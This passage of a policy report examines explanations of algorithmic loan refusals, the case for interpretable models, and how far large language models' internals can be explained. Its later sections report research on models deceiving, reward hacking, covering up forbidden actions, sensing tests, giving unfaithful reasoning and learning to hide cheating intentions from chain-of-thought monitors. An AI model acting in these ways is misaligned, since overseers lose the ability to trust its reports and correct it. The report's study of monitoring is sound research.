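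Every group in the experiment got some explanation, so it can't show whether an explanation is better than none. Three of the five decisions were wrong, presumably a far higher share than at a real lender. A refusal counted as wrong if it didn't match the researchers' own prediction of missed payments, but a cautious bank might defend refusing somebody with a recent debt collection account whatever their income.

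Over 90% of people in every group noticed when the algorithm had used a false fact about the applicant, but at most about half noticed when it had ignored something relevant. Applicants therefore seem well placed to correct their own data but are much less reliable judges of a lending policy. Banks have good reason to put the actual data in a refusal letter, and lawmakers have reason not to depend on applicants to find faults in the model.

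### Changing the outcome

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested explanations of refusals made under fixed rules, including the US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home. Either fact disqualifies it. A language model correctly tells the family that its assets are above the limit. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

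An explanation can help a person reverse a refusal only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every independent reason for it. In six of the seven sets of rules Arunkumar examined, citing only one reason was almost never enough when there were two or more. Across 20 language models, when an explanation gave at least one complete and correct reason, a person who fixed everything it mentioned would still have been refused 37% of the time.

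The strongest models did much better, citing enough facts for 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons. But even models that reasoned before answering often cited too few when there were four or more reasons. Most models did better when asked for every rule that applied. A fuller explanation is of limited use, however, to people who can't change the relevant facts. In all three benefit systems, a large share of the possible refusals with several reasons had no workable remedy.

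Arunkumar tested models' explanations, not people's reactions to them, so real applicants may do worse than these figures suggest. A lender that only adds up points is less prone to the problem, because a gain on one factor can make up for a shortfall on another. Lenders that also apply fixed cutoffs, such as a maximum level of debt, face the same difficulty as the housing agency. Under US guidance, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. Limiting letters to four reasons makes them easier to read, but an omitted fifth reason could lead to the next refusal.

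### Requests and appeals

Much less is known about whether explanations lead to more appeals, or more successful ones. Belton and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little evidence on how different techniques help consumers contest incorrect decisions. Their participants only had to choose between accepting and challenging a decision, whereas a real applicant must also find out how to complain, gather evidence and persuade somebody at the bank. None of the experiments described here followed real applicants from a refusal to the result of an appeal.

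The studies also can't show how many people would ask for an explanation, since participants received one automatically. The rights in Article 86 of the AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive depend on a request. If only one refused applicant in a hundred asks, even a perfect explanation won't help the other 99. CK and the Uber drivers show that determined people can use such rights, but court cases are a poor guide to how often this happens, because people who give up early don't appear in them. Lenders could easily count requests, appeals and reversed decisions, and regulators could require them to publish the figures.

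### Reasons that change nothing

An applicant may want to know why the bank refused them even if they can't do anything about it. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) treats this as a separate concern, distinguishing whether people receive adequate explanations and respectful treatment from whether the outcome is fair and whether the process is fair. A bank could make the right decision by a sound procedure and still treat the applicant badly by refusing to give a reason.

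*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) summarises a study in which clear, individual reasons made both human and machine decisions seem fairer and narrowed the gap between them. But Belton and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues, in which the style of explanation affected perceptions of justice less than the situation did.

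Perceived fairness is a weak basis for a legal duty, because a lender with unfair criteria could improve it by writing kinder letters. The stronger argument is that the lender owes the applicant reasons. Its decision may affect where they live or whether their business survives, and giving reasons treats them as someone who can understand the decision and respond to it. This duty doesn't depend on how many people appeal, so disappointing experimental results don't refute it.

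The argument does require the reasons to be true, since a soothing but false reason is hardly respectful. It also supports giving everyone a reason, including people who don't ask. But it gives little support to long technical explanations, and it may not fit the purpose of the AI Act, where Górski sees explainability as a means of protecting people's wellbeing, not as an aim in itself.

### Testing whether an explanation is "understandable"

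If a law required refusal letters to be "understandable", a bank that tested its letters by asking customers whether they understood could easily pick the least useful one. In the UK experiment, 62% of people who saw the data overview thought they had enough information, and 72% felt confident about challenging a wrong decision. These figures were 16 and 4 points higher in the group that also saw the exact rule, but that group was the worst at judging the decisions.

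Familiar terms can mislead too. In a separate experiment on the cost of credit, the FCA found that people poorly understood the annual percentage rate, a standard measure of borrowing costs, but still used it to decide which product was cheapest overall.

A better test would measure what people do with an explanation. A bank could show draft letters to a few hundred people who resemble its applicants, with deliberate errors in some of the decisions the letters explain. It would then ask them which facts the bank had used, what would change the result, and whether they would challenge the decision. It should report the results for each type of error separately, because the letter that best helps people find wrong data may be the worst at helping them recognise a bad rule. It should also include a group that receives a refusal with no explanation, to check whether the explanation adds anything.

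For loan officers, the test needs cases where the system is right and cases where it is wrong, with separate results for each, because a single accuracy figure would have hidden the pattern in the car experiment. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) has a suitable design, in which participants accept or reject loan requests without AI, with AI alone, or with AI and one of four types of explanation, and the AI is sometimes wrong. The participants should be working loan officers if possible. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* notes that studies frequently test general users on decisions that would require expertise in practice.

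The provider could run the officers' test before selling the system, and the bank could test the letters it writes. The UK's Consumer Duty already requires financial firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications support good outcomes for customers. But a company that designs its own test will be tempted to make it easy, so the regulator should choose the erroneous cases and repeat some of the tests itself. With 240 participants, Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 4 percentage points or more, and a small lender can't afford a trial that size for every letter. It would be cheaper for a regulator or trade association to test standard templates that many lenders could use.

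A bank can check whether a letter's advice works by rerunning the model, without recruiting participants. Arunkumar found that language models asked to judge whether the stated reasons were correct passed nearly every explanation, including those whose advice would lead to another refusal. A strong model did much better when asked whether following the explanation would change the decision. Regulators who review letters should also ask that question.

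## Should important decisions be made only by models simple enough to read?

Readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data fits in a table, as it does for loan applications. Lenders should therefore have to try a readable model before using anything more complicated. A general ban on opaque models is harder to defend, because the newest ones score higher than readable models on tabular benchmarks, and readable models do much worse on images, text and speech.

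### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for such decisions instead of attaching post-hoc explanations to opaque ones. (The journal version appeared in 2019.)

Afroogh and colleagues share the premise that an explanation that was always right could replace the model. A simple stand-in that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the person receiving the explanation can't tell which cases those are. Even a stand-in that matches every output can give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A stand-in based on race might match its predictions closely and tell a defendant "you were flagged because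 you are black", although the model never used race.

The other premise is that readable models are usually almost as accurate as others when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as income or number of arrests. Rudin argues that many different models often perform almost equally well on a limited dataset, and that such a large group probably includes a readable one. Reading a model can also help its developers improve the data. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%, and the team improved its predictions more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

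The argument depends on both premises. If readable models were much less accurate, it might be worth accepting imperfect explanations of a more accurate model.

### Three rules beside COMPAS

COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again. Rudin compares it with a rule list, which a person applies from the top until a rule fits:

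1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS learned this list from records in Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list that minimises:

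share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the accuracy the designer would give up to have one fewer rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute.

Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives on those data, though COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. The extra inputs create more chances for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three. Neither model considers how serious the current charge is. A judge can see this by reading the list, but may not know it if given only a COMPAS score.

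Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it, so the comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it first appears. A duty to disclose the formula might be enough in this case. The rule list is also obviously flawed. It predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no prior offences, though his lawyer could at least see the rule and object to it.

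A scoring system makes finer predictions by adding up points, as lenders' credit scorecards do. One that Rudin describes predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. It adds a point for two or more prior arrests and another for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and subtracts one for release at 40 or over. If neither of its other two items applies, someone with two prior arrests scores 2 if released at 22, for a predicted risk of 73.1%, and 0 if released at 45, for a predicted risk of 26.9%.

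### A model made of curves

An additive model gives each input its own curve:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(existing debt) + f₃(years in current job) + b

An additive model gives each input its own curve, where a weighted sum would use a straight line. The curve for income, for example, could rise steeply up to €30,000 and then flatten out. To see how the model scored an applicant, a loan officer reads the height of each curve at the applicant's value and adds the heights. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that linear models and scoring systems are special cases of additive models. A popular version, the explainable boosting machine, learns its curves with small decision trees and can include terms for pairs of inputs.

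In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained one of these models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using a US health survey with 442,067 respondents. At the threshold they chose, it found 89.0% of the men's cases but only 75.4% of the women's. Anyone reading the fitted model could see that sex entered the calculation through its own term and through terms pairing it with age, general health and smoking.

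Before the researchers edited the model, the gap between men and women averaged 12.8 percentage points over five training runs. Setting every term involving sex to zero reduced it to 4.3 points, and the rest presumably came from other inputs that differ between men and women. Also adjusting the model's constant separately for each sex reduced the gap to 1.0 point.

This is a good demonstration of editing, but the researchers did about as well by giving men and women different thresholds. This approach also worked for XGBoost, an opaque model built from many decision trees. Reading the model helped show where the gap arose, but wasn't necessary for closing it. A US lender probably couldn't use either remedy, because credit law forbids treating applicants differently by sex.

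### How much accuracy does readability cost?

In the heart study, the additive model was almost as accurate as the best opaque model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. The additive model scored 0.843 and the best opaque model 0.844, and all ten models they tested fell within 0.0045 of each other. Removing two inputs that doctors usually record only after diagnosing heart disease had lowered every model's score by about 0.05, so the choice of inputs affected accuracy far more than the choice of model.

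In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan default and explain it afterwards. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that readable and opaque models performed equally well.

Earlier, broader comparisons also found that simple models could predict nearly as well as complex ones. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent comparison that found strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability. It also tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, but included no opaque models for comparison.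 The explainable boosting machine did best overall, but on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will default, the results of most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

Opaque models are sometimes more accurate than models simple enough to read. In the experiments in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model scored 0.917 and an additive one 0.900. The paper concludes that the opaque model with post-hoc explanations kept the extra accuracy and lost little of what the additive model would have shown.

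The most serious challenge comes from TabArena, a public leaderboard that launched with 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, *TabArena*, 2025). It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, so a method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets. The table shows some of the October 2026 results, which *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces.

| Method | Readable? | Elo | Average gap to the best result on each dataset |
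|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1,411 | 17% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes, mostly | 1,254 | 21% |
| Random forest | No | 1,173 | 23% |
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 34% |

The readable boosting machine beats random forests, which are opaque, and is not far behind boosted trees. But the ratings imply that it would lose to Kumo-Tabular on about 98% of datasets. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a large pretrained neural network that can make predictions from a new table without further training. When TabArena launched in June 2025, such models excelled mainly on small datasets. By September 2026, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the top ten consisted entirely of foundation models and highly optimised automated systems. Researchers have begun to study how foundation models work internally, but *TabPFN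 Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes current understanding as very limited.

Rudin's claim about accuracy was therefore stronger in 2018 than it is now. The boosting machine's entry slightly overstates how well readable models perform, because it combines several versions of the model, which are harder to read than one.

However, a bank can't choose a model from the leaderboard alone. A method can win on nearly every dataset by small margins, and a gap of 20% might mean an AUROC of 0.90 where the best model scores 0.92. TabArena also leaves out data that change over time, as lending data do when the economy changes. In the heart study, neither of two earlier foundation models was noticeably better than the additive model, probably because the survey answers contained little more to learn. A bank can find out whether a more complex model predicts better only by testing both kinds on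 its own loans.

### Images, text and speech

Simple models perform much worse than complex ones when individual inputs mean nothing on their own. A model receives a photograph as many thousands of brightness values, and the same dog can appear anywhere in the frame, so an additive model with a curve for each pixel would be almost useless. Sound recordings pose the same problem. For text, an additive model could have a curve for how often each word appears, but it would then give the same score to "often late, never early" and "never late, often early". *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes deep neural networks as generally the best models when data are plentiful.

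Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in image recognition, but argues that developers can build some readability into the network. One design classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head and throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It is about as accurate as the ordinary network it was adapted from. The comparisons determine the answer, which a post-hoc explanation does not. But an opaque network still computes the similarities, so a viewer can see that two throats were matched but not why they were scored as similar. It isn't obvious how to extend the idea to a model that writes text.

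A bank can sometimes avoid the problem by dividing the work between two models. A language model could extract employment dates and income from an applicant's documents, and a readable scorecard could make the prediction. The loan officer could then check the extracted facts against the documents.

### Readable models can still be unfair, misread or too big

The heart model and the rule list both show that a readable model can treat groups unequally. Very simple models may be worse. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that additive models using only a few inputs can miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare groups, and that equally accurate additive models can contradict each other. This complicates Rudin's point about near-ties, because a bank with many good models could pick the one whose curves look fairest. Rudin replies that unfairness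 is much easier to detect and debate in a readable model. That is true if someone independent examines it, which again requires an audit.

People can also misjudge a model they can read. In the UK credit experiment, showing people the exact decision rule made them less likely to challenge a bad refusal.

The number of input pairs can also make a model hard to read. A model with 20 inputs has 190 possible pairs, and the fraud-detection system with 87 inputs would have 3,741. Software normally keeps only the useful pairs, but Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that even these have shapes too irregular for practitioners to interpret meaningfully. Koike's alternative restricts the model to 15 smooth hills or valleys, each based on at most two inputs. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, the typical error was about 100 with one curve per input, 66 with Koike's model and 49 with unrestricted pairs. Accuracy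 did conflict with readability here, but researchers would call both Koike's model and the one with unrestricted pairs interpretable.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine shouldn't insist on readable models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Medical theories about mechanisms have often been wrong, so London thinks verifying that something works matters more than explaining how. If an opaque model detects more cancers in careful tests, rejecting it could lead to avoidable deaths. Afroogh and colleagues rely on a similar view when they propose that experts should certify a system's outputs.

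This argument is persuasive where the opaque model is clearly better and the tests resemble actual use. But many models aren't tested the way drugs are. A clinical trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, while developers often test a model only on old records, where a dangerous mistake can improve its score. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. In the records, patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A model that recommended sending them home would have scored well on those records. The researchers could see the error in an additive model and remove it.

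Unlike drugs, models can also depend on local details. Rudin cites a neural network that used the word "portable" on chest X-rays, which described the equipment rather than the disease. Hospitals should test each model locally, as London could reply, but verification then takes more work than the comparison with aspirin suggests.

The argument is also weaker outside medicine. A patient mostly wants the treatment to work, but a rejected applicant may want to contest the decision, and a slightly more accurate score doesn't help them do so.

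### A duty to justify an opaque model

Rudin proposes two rules. The stronger would forbid using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Neither rule sacrifices accuracy, so the objection about lost lives applies to a complete ban on opaque models but not to these rules.

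None of the laws compared earlier in this report imposes either duty. The European Banking Authority came close in a 2021 discussion paper on the models banks use to calculate their capital. It recommended that banks avoid overly complex models where simpler ones give similar results. This advice concerned banks' own financial risk and gave applicants no rights.

The stronger rule would be difficult to write. A developer can show that the readable models it tried did worse, but not that every readable model would. A company selling an opaque model would also have good reason to try half-heartedly, because publishing a simple formula could destroy its profits, as Rudin acknowledges. The law would also have to define "readable" and "equally well". Regulators could define "readable" by limiting the number of terms or rules, which Billa and colleagues count to compare similar models. For "equally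 well", they could copy Bin Tareaf and colleagues, who decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 0.005 in AUROC as unimportant. By that standard, the heart clinic would have to use the additive model, while a developer whose opaque model scored 0.917 against 0.900 for a readable one could keep it.

The weaker rule seems a sensible start for credit scoring. A regulator could name two or three free methods, including the explainable boosting machine, and have an independent tester run them on the lender's past loans. This would cost little because the lender already has the data. If the readable model performed nearly as well as the opaque one, the lender would have to say why it still preferred the opaque one. Switching would also make its refusal letters more reliable, because Günther and colleagues showed that a lender can read from a single decision tree exactly how far its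 advice to an applicant holds.

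## How far can the inside of a large language model be explained?

No readable model can do the work of a large language model, so explaining one requires analysing the opaque model itself. Researchers can now identify many of the concepts a model is using at a given moment, and can sometimes show that one of them changed its answer. But nobody can give a complete account of how the model works, and the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind that were aiming for one have turned to more limited goals. No provider could meet a legal duty to supply such an account. A duty to run checks on a model's internal activity, and to report how often the checks fail, is more realistic.

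### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it holds a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and passes the list through dozens of layers that each use it to compute something to add to it. The model uses the final list to score every token that could come next. The weights stay the same after training, but the activations are different for every text. If a bank used a language model to assess loan files, researchers would look at the activations to find out what it did with one applicant's file.

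Each layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron is a small calculation whose result, called its activation, is large for some inputs and close to zero for the rest. When the activation is large, the neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the list of numbers that the layer passes on. A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as debt or the Russian language.

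Early research suggested that not every neuron matches a single feature, which makes networks harder to explain. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. Much of mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains a network's behaviour from its internal activity and components, has tried to untangle those combinations.

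### Linear probes

A linear probe has the same form as a simple credit formula, with activations in place of income and debt:

probe score = w₁ × activation₁ + w₂ × activation₂ + … + b

Researchers record a model's activations on texts they have labelled, for example as honest or deceptive. They then fit a set of weights that turns the activations into a score, so that the score separates the two groups. The model itself stays unchanged.

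In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a probe to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They tested it on situations unlike its training examples, including one in which the model conceals insider trading. When set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. They still considered it too weak for a robust defence.

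Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies the method to reward hacking, which is cheating to get a high score on a task. The company, which sells interpretability tools, found a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating and built probes that can monitor for it in real time.

A probe can show that a model's activations contain certain information, but not whether the model uses it. A model reading a loan file will probably represent the applicant's sex, because the file contains a first name, but this may have no effect on its recommendation. To test whether it does, researchers have to remove the pattern that represents sex and see whether the recommendation changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that research from 2016 to 2019 catalogued a wide range of information present in activations,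 and urges care in drawing conclusions from it. Probes also detect only the information researchers choose to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without anybody naming them first. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them:

activations ≈ f₁ × pattern₁ + f₂ × pattern₂ + f₃ × pattern₃ + …

Training penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the use of many patterns at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one token. Researchers then label each pattern by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. A dictionary can contain millions of patterns, too many for people to label, so researchers often use other language models to label them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source system for writing and scoring these labels.

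In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a pattern in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model received a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge or text that mentioned it in any of several languages. To check this, they held the pattern's activity at ten times its normal maximum, and the model described itself as the bridge.

This is good evidence about one pattern, but the dictionary as a whole can still leave out a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that when researchers replaced the activations at a single layer with the version rebuilt from the dictionary, the model usually predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The missing part could easily include whatever a safety inspector was looking for. Barez and colleagues list other faults, including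 patterns that never become active, duplicates, and dictionaries that differ from one training run to the next.

DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they expected a probe built on a few readable patterns to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. They also think they learned little in the first six months, because they measured how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, and nobody knew how accurate they needed to be for any practical purpose.

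### Tracing the steps

Knowing which concepts are active doesn't explain how one leads to another. To trace the steps, researchers at Anthropic replaced parts of a model with a more readable stand-in, made of patterns like those in a sparse autoencoder. For each prompt, they then calculated how strongly each active pattern influenced the others and the final answer, and mapped these influences in a graph.

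In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues used this method on Claude Haiku 3.5 as it completed a rhyme beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The word "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second (recounted in Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Lindsey's team checked this by suppressing the "rabbit" pattern in the original model, which then ended the line with a different word.

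The team estimates that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding the graph for even a short prompt took hours. Rudin's objection to simple stand-ins for credit models also applies here. A stand-in can produce the right output by a different process from the original model's, so the test on the original model matters more than the graph.

### The Jacobian lens

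The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, turns activations into a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by asking how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would alter the final activations, at the current token and at later ones. They average the answer over a thousand varied texts:

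J = average of (change in final activations ÷ small change in activations at this layer)

Each layer has its own J, a large table of numbers. To read a list of activations, researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's ordinary last step, which converts final activations into scores for words. The few words with the highest scores are those the activations generally make the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over many texts is important because it removes effects peculiar to one context.

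The words the lens shows often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read faulty computer code, or search results that contained hidden instructions, the lens showed that the model had registered the problem. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* gives a simpler example, in which somebody asks an open model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model correctly answers eight without writing any intermediate steps, though it first has to work out that the animal is a spider.

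Gurnee and colleagues tested such intermediate steps by swapping them. If the model completes "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" with Paris by using France as an intermediate step, then replacing the pattern for France with the one for Italy should change the answer to Rome. Such swaps did change the answers to two-step questions.

Anthropic asked DeepMind's Neel Nanda to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) considers a less interesting explanation, that "France" and "Paris" are such similar patterns that exchanging one partly exchanges the other. But that explanation wouldn't predict the result in the middle layers, where exchanging the country had a much larger effect than exchanging the capital. In an attempt to reproduce the result on an open model, however, the two exchanges were about equally effective for some prompts.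 Nanda was also impressed by an arithmetic test in which the intermediate results appeared in successive bands of layers, in the order a person would calculate them.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Nanda expects it to miss some concepts and report others that aren't there, and points out that it shows which intermediate results a model holds but not how the model computes them. In *Circuits Updates* in October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released a version that discards the noisiest data from the average and finds intermediate steps more reliably.

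### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a language model together. The first receives a list of activations and writes a description. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training minimises the average of:

‖original activations − rebuilt activations‖²

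A description is good by this measure if the second copy can rebuild the original activations from it. After training, the second copy recovered 60–80% of their variation.

Anthropic used the tool on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied in Russian to people writing in English. The descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The researchers followed this lead to the training data and found faulty examples in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

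The researchers also repeated the carrot rhyme experiment on Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in a text description of the model's activations, converted the edited text back into activations, and used them to steer the model. When this worked, the model wrote a line about a mouse or a house, but it worked only about half the time.

The descriptions can contain falsehoods. Given a text about a dynasty, the tool might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The descriptions are therefore useful to an investigator who will check the claims, but unsuitable as evidence on their own. If a description of a loan file mentioned a bankruptcy, somebody would still have to check the file. The training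 score can't remove the problem, because a description can contain the right information overall and still include a false sentence.

### Two teams lower their aims

In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that DeepMind's team had given up pursuing near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks, and would instead choose specific safety problems, measure progress on them directly, and use the simplest method that worked. They said the larger goal still seemed far out of reach, though they didn't rule out success with more time. A few months earlier, in an interview summarised by Wiblin, Nanda had said the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

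Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main goal had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text were making good progress. Demand for practical help had also grown. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why.

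Some researchers think the change is a mistake. One reply to the DeepMind announcement argued that nobody could have planned the practical benefits of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that demanding results within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. That may be right about science, but lawmakers need to know what providers can do when a duty takes effect, and two of the best-equipped teams in the world agree on what that is.

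### Are neurons readable after all?

The most optimistic recent evidence concerns single neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had abandoned neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped popularise the idea of superposition, now thinks the original evidence for it was misread. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job when positive and negative activations were counted separately. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

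On this account, much of the apparent confusion comes from neurons that first respond to one thing and then to related things as well. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would think the combination was arbitrary.

Cammarata calls the essay informal and warns against relying heavily on the 90% figure, which depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it and on what counts as one job. But Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, report a similar finding. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

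If this holds up, it removes one of the main obstacles to reading a model directly, but it doesn't explain the whole model. Qwen3-32B has well over a million neurons, so leaving even 2% unexplained leaves tens of thousands. Clear labels on every neuron also wouldn't show what the neurons do in combination, just as reading each rule in the fraud-detection system's 250 trees doesn't show what the trees do together.

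Practical results are mixed too. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text without further training. These neurons usually did better than keyword searches but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

### What the tools do in production

Anthropic now uses interpretability tools before and after it releases a model. During the audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model's activations represented a conversation as a test, although the model had not written that it was one. Lindsey reports that Anthropic monitors deployed models with systems based on tools that translate activations into text. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

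It is unclear how much the tools add to reading what a model writes. A reader who commented on Nanda's review tested the Jacobian lens on a small open model that secretly followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behaviour, and a crude method that only counted words scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance for calling the lens better. The lens detected no hidden behaviour in control inputs without hints, so the error Nanda had warned about did not occur. This was one informal test on one model, but few published results include such a simple comparison.

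### Could the model's written reasoning serve instead?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this text without special tools, and it looks like an explanation. A bank could keep its model's reasoning about each loan application and show the relevant part to the loan officer or even the applicant.

A model's written explanation of its answer may not reflect what determined that answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always A. The models often chose A again and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. In questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, they justified stereotyped answers with other details from the question. This is a concern for lenders, because a model influenced by an applicant's name could convincingly attribute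 its decision to the applicant's debt.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025 on newer models trained to reason at length. They added hints about the answer to the questions. In most cases where a hint changed the model's choice, the written reasoning didn't mention the hint. Lindsey's tracing work also showed that Claude Haiku 3.5 added two numbers by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately. When asked how it had done so, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

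Written reasoning that is unfaithful in these ways can still be monitorable, meaning that somebody reading it could detect bad behaviour. When a model cannot do a task without writing down the steps, those steps have to contain much of the reasoning, and a model planning something complicated is likely to reveal the plan. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI caught a model cheating on programming tasks largely because it had written that it intended to.

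They also found that the advantage is easy to lose. When they penalised the model in training for writing about cheating, it learned to leave out its intention and kept cheating. A law that punished providers for incriminating reasoning would create the same pressure on a larger scale, so regulators would see less incriminating text and learn less from it.

The more basic problem is that models need written steps less and less. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Boyuan Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November that the ability to reason without writing steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns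 to predict text. Providers therefore can't easily avoid the problem while they keep improving their models. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported a decline in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

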